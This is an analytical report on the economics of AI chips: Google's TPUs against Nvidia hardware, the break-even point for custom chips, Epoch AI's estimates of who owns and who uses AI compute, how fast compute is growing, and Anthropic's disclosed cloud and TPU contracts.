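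In SemiAnalysis's *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights that anyone can download, on Ironwood and two Nvidia Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. When each user received 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, a million tokens cost $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. Nvidia's chips were faster in most settings, but Ironwood's lower cost of ownership offset its slower speed.

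Ironwood's advantage was largest when each user received only 20 tokens a second. It then produced 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200, but users waited 5.4 seconds for the first word instead of 3.8. The costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates, so a buyer with a different contract could get a different result. The tests used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips still led when they used 4-bit numbers, which lower the quality of the answers somewhat. The GB300 rack, a larger Nvidia system, was about 30 percent better value than Ironwood in the middle of the range, partly because it used a way of dividing up the work that Google's public software did not yet support.

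Google and its partners spent hundreds of hours optimizing the model for Ironwood. One change to how the chip fetched data made a small model generate text 49 percent faster on the same hardware. That gain is about as large as Ironwood's biggest advantage over the B200, so a few months of programming could reverse a comparison like this one.

CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is valuable for the same reason. Ibarra and colleagues note that programmers have written tools for it for almost 20 years and that the most popular open-source programs for running AI models support Nvidia's chips first. A small company can therefore download a new model and expect it to run well on those chips. Google kept its best TPU tools to itself, so outsiders needed engineers who could write low-level code. Google is now adapting PyTorch, which most AI researchers already use, to run directly on TPUs, but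 programmers will still have to tune the most demanding parts by hand. Nvidia can spread the cost of CUDA over every chip it sells, while a company that designs a chip for itself has to recover its software costs from its own use.

Vendors' claims about value for money are harder to check than their chips' peak speeds. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Kurian told investors Google offers 80 percent better price-performance for inference, and that he presented this as a difference from other providers. However, Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives the same figure for TPU 8i's improvement over Google's previous chip. If Kurian was repeating that figure, it doesn't measure how TPUs compare with Nvidia's products.

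### When a custom chip pays for itself

A custom chip is worth designing if the company will use enough of them:

N > F / s, where s = q·M − C

N is the number of chips the company uses. F is the fixed cost of the design and its software. M is the cost of buying and running one merchant chip over its life, and C is the same cost for a custom chip. q is how much work the custom chip does compared with the merchant chip. s is the resulting saving on each custom chip.

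In an example with invented numbers, F is $1 billion, M is $50,000, C is $30,000 and q is 0.9. The saving per chip is 0.9 × $50,000 − $30,000 = $15,000, so the design pays for itself after about 67,000 chips. If poor software lowers q to 0.7, the saving falls to $5,000 and the company needs 200,000 chips. At 0.6, the saving is zero and the company never recovers the $1 billion.

The formula fits some of the history. Google decided against a special chip in 2006 because its few suitable programs could run on spare computers at almost no cost, which made M close to zero. In 1995, researchers built workstations around a chip that ran neural networks 25 times faster than an ordinary workstation did. The first TPU had a similar advantage, but the researchers made only 25 machines, while the TPU had a customer that needed more than 100,000.

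Much of the saving comes from paying a smaller margin to the seller. Google designs TPUs with Broadcom. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, manufactures them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip costs $10,000 to produce, including TSMC's profit. A seller with a 70 percent gross margin would charge about $33,300 for it, and a design partner with a 50 percent margin would charge $20,000. The company with the custom design would save about $13,300 on every chip, even if the chip were no better.

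The actual margins on TPUs are mostly private. Patel and colleagues describe Broadcom's margin as hefty but significantly lower than Nvidia's, and note that Nvidia also earns its margin on the rest of the server, including the switches and cables. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip designer MediaTek has joined the eighth-generation programme, ending Broadcom's exclusive role, which may put pressure on Broadcom's share.

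SemiAnalysis's estimates give a rough figure for Google's savings. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that each Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour. Patel and colleagues estimated that Ironwood cost Google about 44 percent less than Nvidia's GB200 would, which implies about $1.84 an hour for the Nvidia chip. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10 percent lower, so doing an hour of Ironwood's work on the Nvidia chip would cost 0.9 × $1.84, or $1.66. Google therefore saves 63 cents an hour per Ironwood chip, or about $22,000 over four years of constant use.

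At that rate, Google would recover a fixed cost of $1 billion after about 46,000 chips and $5 billion after about 230,000. The first part of Anthropic's 2025 order was for 400,000 chips. The calculation combines estimates from two dates and uses peak speed as a guide to delivered speed, so it could easily be wrong by half. Still, it suggests that a company on Google's scale can recover the cost of even a very expensive design, while a start-up with 5,000 chips can't.

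Customers who rent or buy TPUs get only part of the saving. Patel and colleagues estimated that a TPU could cost a large outside customer up to 30 percent less than a GB200, compared with 44 percent less for Google. The Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak expects Google to earn a gross margin of 30 percent on the TPUs it sells. The saving can also shrink if Nvidia responds. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30 percent before it had used any TPUs, because Nvidia offered investment to keep it as a customer. In that case, Google's spending on chips made computing cheaper for a direct rival.

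### Other companies' chips

Jouppi and colleagues credit the first TPU with prompting a surge of investment in AI chips. Within four months of its announcement in May 2016, Intel had bought two AI chip start-ups, Nervana and Movidius. Over 18 months, venture capitalists put $1.5 billion into 45 such companies. Investment later grew to about $3 billion a year, across more than 100 start-ups. The Google engineers are not neutral judges of their own influence, and the success of neural networks on Nvidia's GPUs was another good reason to invest.

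Amazon has gone furthest among Google's direct imitators. By late 2025, the best models from Google and Anthropic ran mainly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Patel and colleagues. Leading developers therefore no longer depend entirely on Nvidia.

Before it designed its own accelerators, Microsoft installed FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, in a 2015 project named Catapult. Google had also started with FPGAs but gave them up because they couldn't compete with GPUs. To get the best from Catapult, users had to write long programs in a language for describing circuits, whereas Google's developers could write short ones in the software they already used. Microsoft presented its first custom accelerator, Maia 100, at a chip conference in 2024. Maia 200 followed in January 2026 and was designed to produce 30 percent more output per dollar.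 That is a modest advantage after such a late start, and Microsoft still trails Amazon in finding outside customers for its chips.

Meta began more narrowly, with a chip for training the systems that rank posts and recommend content. The chip, called the MTIA 300, entered production in mid-2026. Meta runs these systems on a huge scale, so it has enough work for a specialised chip. It is developing later versions with Broadcom to run chatbots and other generative models, and the most advanced is due in late 2027.

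Huawei makes its Ascend accelerators for different reasons. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022 and has cut Huawei off from TSMC. For a Chinese developer, the alternative to an Ascend chip may be an older Nvidia chip or none at all. The break-even formula then needs a different M, because the price of a merchant chip is not useful if nobody will sell it. An Ascend chip can be worth buying even if it is slower and uses more power. Export controls make Huawei's chips worse by limiting who can manufacture them, but they also give Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

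Several well-funded efforts went badly, including Tesla's Dojo, a training chip for self-driving cars. Graphcore's chip had 1,472 small processors with 900 megabytes of memory beside them, but it lacked the large separate memory that rivals used, a serious weakness once models outgrew the memory on the chip. Graphcore entered systems of at most 256 chips in the benchmark, when Google and Nvidia were entering more than 4,000, and SoftBank bought the company in 2024. Intel dropped Nervana's chips in 2020, soon after buying another start-up, Habana, whose accelerators have never seriously threatened Nvidia's. Intel had plenty of money and its own factories, so its failure is good evidence that money isn't enough to build a competitive AI chip. Google's chip designers had an advantage that Intel's lacked, because they worked with the people who would use the chips.

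### Research that suits the hardware

Chips can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though another may have been just as good. She argues that specialised chips make this fit more important, because they greatly speed up popular methods but not others.

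The grid in a TPU shows how this can happen. Ironwood's grids are 256 units wide, and the software fills any unused part with zeros. In a Transformer, each "attention head" compares words using lists of numbers. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, those lists are 128 numbers long, so half of the grid multiplies zeros during that step. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use lists of 64, so at most a quarter of the grid does useful work. On an Nvidia GPU, which has smaller grids, the shorter lists reduce efficiency very little. Ibarra and colleagues conclude that researchers increasingly need to choose such dimensions with the chip in mind.

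Google deliberately adapts its models to its chips. Jouppi and colleagues described a program that searches for versions of a model that run well on TPU v4. It made one of Google's recommendation systems more than 10 percent faster, an improvement that had previously taken a team of more than ten experts about half a year. The same practice leads designers to fit their models to whichever chip they have.

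The strongest evidence against Hooker's worry is the Transformer. Google was already well into designing TPU v2 in May 2016, a year before the Transformer paper, and the basic layout of its training chips has hardly changed since. Yet Transformers rose from nothing to 74 percent of the work on those chips by 2026, so specialised hardware did not keep a new idea out. Hooker could reply that the Transformer was lucky, since it consists largely of big matrix multiplications, which TPUs do best. Recurrent networks, which read text in order, made up 29 percent of Google's inference in 2016 and have since almost disappeared. One of them ran only 1.2 times faster on the first TPU than on an Intel processor.

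Transformers may have become dominant because they produced better results, because they suited the chips, or both. To find out which, somebody would have to spend as much on chips for recurrent networks as the industry has spent on chips for Transformers, which is unlikely. Investment in chips has clearly sped up progress on the approach that AI researchers took. If a better approach existed, the same investment has made it more expensive to find.

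### AI that helps design chips

AI could speed up its own progress by improving the chips it runs on, including their layout. Engineers try to place a chip's large blocks, such as memories, so that the wires between them are short. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a Google team trained a program to do this by trial and error and reported layouts that were "superior or comparable to human experts". Google later published the method in *Nature* and named it AlphaChip.

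Other chip researchers doubted that AlphaChip beat older software. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares it with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. Simulated annealing produced better layouts with much less computing. AlphaChip's supporters reject such criticism in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Google has used AlphaChip on real products, including parts of chips with more than 500 blocks.

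To answer their opponents, the critics trained AlphaChip from scratch, also started from the trained version that Google released in August 2024, and included a test with 532 blocks. On that test, simulated annealing still produced shorter wiring and scored better on AlphaChip's own measure of quality. Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works, but doesn't establish that it works better than the alternative. The public tests favour the critics, although the chip designs tested may differ from Google's own.

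AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, has a broader use. A language model proposes changes to a program, a separate test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google has credited it with simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using it to improve code that calculates with encrypted data. Code improvements like this can be as useful as a better chip, and a company can install them the same day.

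Published gains in chip design itself are still fairly small. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that rewrites the software for laying out circuits on an FPGA. Across five designs, it improved an overall score by at most 2.7 percent. It reduced signal delay, which limits a chip's speed, by at most 9.8 percent.

Even a much better design tool would shorten only part of the two to three years that Google says it takes to design, manufacture and install a new accelerator. AI can do little to speed up manufacturing, but it may let companies design more chips at once. Google announced four TPU systems in 2026, two of them variants of the other two, after years of releasing a new generation about every two years.

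## Estimates of who owns AI computing power and who uses it

A company with cheaper chips can afford more of them, but it may rent many of them to its rivals. Understanding how Google's TPUs and similar programmes have affected competition therefore requires counting chips by both owner and user. Companies publish few of these numbers. The most complete estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which released estimates of ownership in April 2026 and of use by five frontier developers in September.

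### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI's estimates start with chip sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but seldom the number of chips sold. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, its researchers split that revenue among Nvidia's chip models and divide each part by an estimated price. For the H100 and H200, Nvidia's main chips of 2023 and 2024, they assumed a price between $22,000 and $30,000 in 2025. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue could represent 333,000 to 455,000 chips.

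Nvidia's chief executive later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for the older chips and about 15 percent too low for the newer ones.

The figures for custom chips are less certain. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a price per chip, which it derives from production costs and Broadcom's margin. In January 2026 it changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying, which raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36 percent. In March it adopted a figure that Amazon had disclosed for Trainium2, and its count of those chips fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Revisions this large are a good reason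 to ignore small differences between the estimates for different companies.

The second step is to divide the chips among owners. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with financial analysts' estimates. Analysts credited Meta with about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in 88 percent of that revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11 percent. Epoch AI had no fresh analyst figures for most of 2025, so it made a reasonable guess that Meta's share had risen to about 13 percent. Meta's capital expenditure was growing so fast that an 11 percent share would have meant a falling proportion of it going to Nvidia.

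Finally, Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Both speeds are for 8-bit operations. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these a second and Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100, and 700,000 of them come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. An Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

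H100-equivalents are calculated from peak speed, so they can misstate how much computing a chip delivers in practice. If SemiAnalysis is right that Google's Ironwood chip delivers more of its peak than Nvidia's Blackwell does, the conversion understates Google's newest capacity. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, since memory speed matters more in inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a poor guide to how many customers a company can serve.

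Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two from bottom to top. The totals include chips still waiting to be installed and chips that companies have retired. In a market growing this fast, old chips make up little of the total, so retirements matter less than installation delays.

### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs provided almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), or about three quarters. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle got most of their compute from Nvidia chips.

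Google's first place depends on its own chips, called TPUs. It had only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, while Meta had about 1.8 million from Nvidia alone. But without TPUs, Google would have bought more Nvidia chips, so subtracting the TPUs from its total doesn't show how much the TPU programme added.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter item about the same data gave lower figures, about two thirds, up from about 60 percent. Ownership became somewhat more concentrated by either set of figures.

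Oracle's place among the five suggests that a company can own a lot of compute without a long chip programme. It spent about $7 billion on capital equipment in 2023 and about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, mostly on computing hardware that other companies had designed. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had built data centres with more than 550,000 H100-equivalents of computing power by the end of 2025. Both companies were able to build this capacity by spending heavily and moving quickly, at least while Nvidia was willing to sell them chips.

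Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of total AI computing power, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. The figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. One estimate put smuggling at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, well under the millions China would need to close much of the gap.

### Who used them

For the second count, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The medians and 90 percent ranges below are in millions of H100-equivalents.

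| Developer | Median | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI |

"Use" here means having the chips available. A rented chip counts even while it sits idle.

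OpenAI's figure has the best support, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out which Nvidia chips that power would run, which gave about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Power rose between nine- and tenfold in two years, but computing power rose about 17-fold because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the estimate against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the main estimate. For the end of 2024 the two methods agree less closely, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

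Anthropic's figure comes from a weaker source, a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. That would be nearly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Trainium chips and TPUs. The ranges for the two companies overlap, but Epoch AI is nearly certain that OpenAI had more capacity, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money.

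The two figures also differ in what they include. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI counts that capacity because Anthropic pays for it. But Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, which could add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's total.

SpaceXAI's chips are easier to locate because most are in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is 635,000 in its documentation and 615,000 in its announcement.

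### Why the largest owner was not clearly the largest user

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, yet its own laboratory may have had less. Epoch AI gets from one number to the other like this:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents.
2. About 69 percent were up and running, because chips take weeks or months to install. That leaves 3.42 million.
3. Half of those served Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind's models took an estimated 35 percent of this half.
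4. The other half served Google itself. DeepMind took an estimated 57 percent, and the rest went to systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos, and to many other products.
5. DeepMind's overall share was therefore 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 57, or 46 percent, which comes to about 1.58 million.

Google itself supplied only the even split between Google Cloud and everything else. Epoch AI's range is 20 to 61 percent for the 35 percent estimate and 40 to 81 percent for the 57 percent estimate. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's median if it had received 51 percent of the running chips instead of 46, so the two are nearly equally likely to rank first. There is some reason to favour DeepMind, because SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research took about 40 percent of Google's compute, not counting inference for Gemini's users.

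Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but recommendation systems for Facebook and Instagram used roughly half of those in operation. Epoch AI calls its split between these systems and Meta's laboratory "pretty rough", because Meta has never published a breakdown.

A recommendation system that keeps people watching can earn more money than a chatbot, so giving it half the chips is reasonable. But counting all of a company's chips then exaggerates its effort in frontier AI. The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The main assumption in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that 16 million were running worldwide, which would mean the five used about 38 percent. By comparison, the five largest owners had about 71 percent of all the chips sold. The computing power that the five developers didn't use probably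 went to smaller developers, open models, and AI for images, biology and robots.

Google could move chips from its other businesses to DeepMind. This would multiply DeepMind's compute by at most about 2.2, and to reach that limit Google would have to break contracts with cloud customers and severely damage the advertising business that funds its other work. A developer whose compute quadruples every year grows by the same factor in about seven months.

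Renting didn't stop Anthropic and OpenAI from expanding their computing power, either. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates rose about 5.7-fold for Anthropic and 4.5-fold for OpenAI, compared with 3.8-fold for DeepMind and 4-fold for Meta's laboratory. The ranges are too wide to confirm this ranking, but they give no sign that the owners, Google and Meta, were growing faster.

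### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published estimates of use for the end of 2026, but newer figures give some idea of how the ranking is changing. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centres by September. It was renting about 280,000 of them, possibly more, to Anthropic. The older site, Colossus 1, was once the world's largest AI data centre, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user.

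Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers and most went to research and development. OpenAI had split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the whole first half of the year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. OpenAI still planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, so Anthropic was behind but catching up.

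TPU production has also jumped. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is about half the computing power Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Some TPUs now go to outside buyers such as Anthropic, so Epoch AI can no longer assume that every new TPU belongs to Google.

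### Compute and the quality of models

Google owned far more chips than Anthropic or OpenAI, but its models did not lead the rankings in autumn 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests into one scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI announced the record in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equalled about four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

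Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index in November and ranked OpenAI's best model second. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, although Meta has a stronger version that this score doesn't cover. OpenAI and the developer of Fable 5.2 rent nearly all their chips, yet their models scored well above Muse Wonder, even though Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than either company used.

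Among these developers, more compute did not reliably mean a better model. Anthropic probably had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its best model was at least as good the following autumn. On tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 percentage points. But the compute estimates are almost a year older than the models, and Anthropic's capacity has grown a great deal since. A fair comparison would require knowing how much compute went into each model, which the companies do not disclose.

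Compute may still be important. All five developers had more than half a million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI chose them because they were among the largest users, so the comparison doesn't show how a developer with 20,000 would do. Chinese developers provide better evidence of how a shortage of compute affects progress. Chinese companies owned about a twentieth of the world's compute, and in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The shortage seems to have delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, although developers of open models can also learn from the closed models ahead of them, and some Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

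### How fast compute is growing

A company's compute grows when it spends more and when each dollar buys more:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, a factor of 1.3. The table applies that to recent growth in spending.

| | Spending, per year | Compute per dollar | Compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
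| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | × 1.7 | × 1.3 | × 2.2 |
| OpenAI | × 3 | × 1.3 | × 3.9 |
| Anthropic | × 4 | × 1.3 | × 5.2 |

The result for hyperscalers is a little low. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. One likely reason for the gap between the hyperscaler result and this estimate is that AI chips take up a growing share of capital expenditure, so spending on them rises faster than the total. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the combined computing power of all chips sold so far has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth will slow too, because a total can't keep growing faster than the quarterly additions to it.

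For renters, compute per dollar also depends on what the chips' owners charge. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent during the year. For a company signing new contracts, that increase cancels a year of improvement in chips, so tripling its spending buys only three times the compute.

By the same arithmetic, a decade of work on TPUs may have put Google roughly half a year ahead of where the same budget would have taken it with Nvidia's chips. The estimates in the previous section imply that a dollar Google spends on Ironwood buys about 1.6 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on Nvidia's chips. At 2.5-fold growth a year, new capacity takes about six months to grow by that factor. If Google saves the same proportion every year, its lead stays at about half a year.

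### When spare capacity runs out

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small part of it. They probably used between 15 and 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and they could take over capacity that other companies were using or would otherwise have bought. Epoch AI calls the remainder headroom, and its example shows how quickly it could go. Two laboratories start with 20 percent of the total. Their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, so each year their share is multiplied by 4/3:

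share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

If the share is multiplied by 4/3 each year, it doubles in log 2 ÷ log (4/3) years, or about two and a half. This assumes that the world's total triples each year, which now looks high. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, the share is multiplied by 1.6 each year and doubles in about a year and a half.

| Years from the start | Share if the world grows threefold | Share if the world grows 2.5-fold |
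|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | none left to take |
| 5 | 84% | none left to take |

Neither column is a forecast, because the two laboratories would have trouble getting more computing power long before they reached 80 percent. Much of the remaining capacity is under long contracts, and Google and Meta won't hand over the chips that run their advertising. Signs of this difficulty appeared in April 2026, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that demand for compute exceeded supply, even though hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year.

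After that, the leading developers can add compute only as fast as the industry makes chips. If chips improve 1.3-fold a year, total spending would have to roughly triple each year (4 ÷ 1.3) to keep the developers' compute growing fourfold. Starting from Epoch AI's suggested figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9 percent of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise growth in compute will slow. That would weaken one of the main causes of AI progress, but progress could continue because chips would keep improving and researchers could still train new models with the compute they had.

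Slower growth in the world's stock of AI chips would probably hurt latecomers more than the leaders. The stock now grows 2.5-fold a year, so 60 percent of the chips at the end of any year are less than a year old. A newcomer with enough money can compete for those new chips, much as xAI did. If growth fell to 1.3-fold, only 23 percent would be new, and a newcomer would have to persuade somebody to give up chips already in use. Long contracts already make it harder for newcomers to get chips, because buyers reserve much of the new capacity before it exists.

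Lenders have so far been generous. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and investors have since lent nearly that amount for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt for the chips. Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 percent on the part without a guarantee, which also ranks lower for repayment. A latecomer without a chip supplier's backing would pay more, if it could borrow that much at all.

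Scarcity mostly benefits the owners of chips, because they can charge higher rents. An owner that also builds models can decide whether its own laboratory or a paying rival gets the next data centre. Choosing its own laboratory costs more as rents rise, because Google, for example, can't rent out the chips it gives DeepMind. SpaceX has its own frontier laboratory and still chose to rent out part of its capacity. Owning a chip's design also doesn't let a company get more chips whenever it needs them. Google has more compute than any other company, yet it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026.

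Companies that rent computing power are trying to depend less on its owners. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres and spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Commitments on that scale would protect it from being outbid in a shortage, but it would still have to pay if demand for its models fell.

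## Contracts and accounts: how chip investment reaches rival developers

The companies that own most AI chips rent or sell many of them to competitors, so how a chip programme affects competition depends partly on the terms of those deals. Most of these terms were secret until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO) and had to disclose what it owed its suppliers and when it could stop paying.

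### How the TPU became a product

Google kept the TPU to itself until 2018, then rented it out only through its own cloud. This business grew much larger with Anthropic's October 2025 order for about one gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom, which it called its "most significant compute commitment to date". Tom's Hardware puts the addition at 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

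Google also began to sell TPUs outright. Meta was in talks in November 2025 to install them in its own data centres, and Google recorded its first revenue from direct sales in the second quarter of 2026. On 27 October, Oracle announced that it would offer TPUs to its cloud customers for the first time, as 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026) reports. It plans to start in 2027. Customers who buy TPUs, or rent them from Oracle, depend less on Google's cloud terms, but they will still need Google and its manufacturing partners for the next generation of chips.

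OpenAI may also become a customer for Google's AI chips. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* relies on one unnamed person and gives no price or quantity, and both companies declined to comment, so the purchase could still fall through. It would fit with OpenAI's announcement a week earlier that it would offer its models through Google Cloud, which was reported in ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026).

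OpenAI has also benefited from the TPU programme through the head of its chip team, Richard Ho, who used to work on TPUs. Google paid for some of the experience that OpenAI is now using to design a competing chip, Jalapeño, which OpenAI plans to start using late in 2026. Nvidia will remain a far larger supplier, however. Its chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030.

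### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The main record of these deals is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before an IPO. Anthropic amended it on 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the amended minimum payments, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains when Anthropic can leave each agreement.

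| Agreement | Amount | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | As for Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As for Google, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
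| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| TPU lease | $125.2 billion | Five years | Some defaults would make much of the rent due at once |
| Later TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Cost depends on delivery, pricing and how Anthropic deploys the chips |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the first version of the filing and rose by almost $7 billion in a week.

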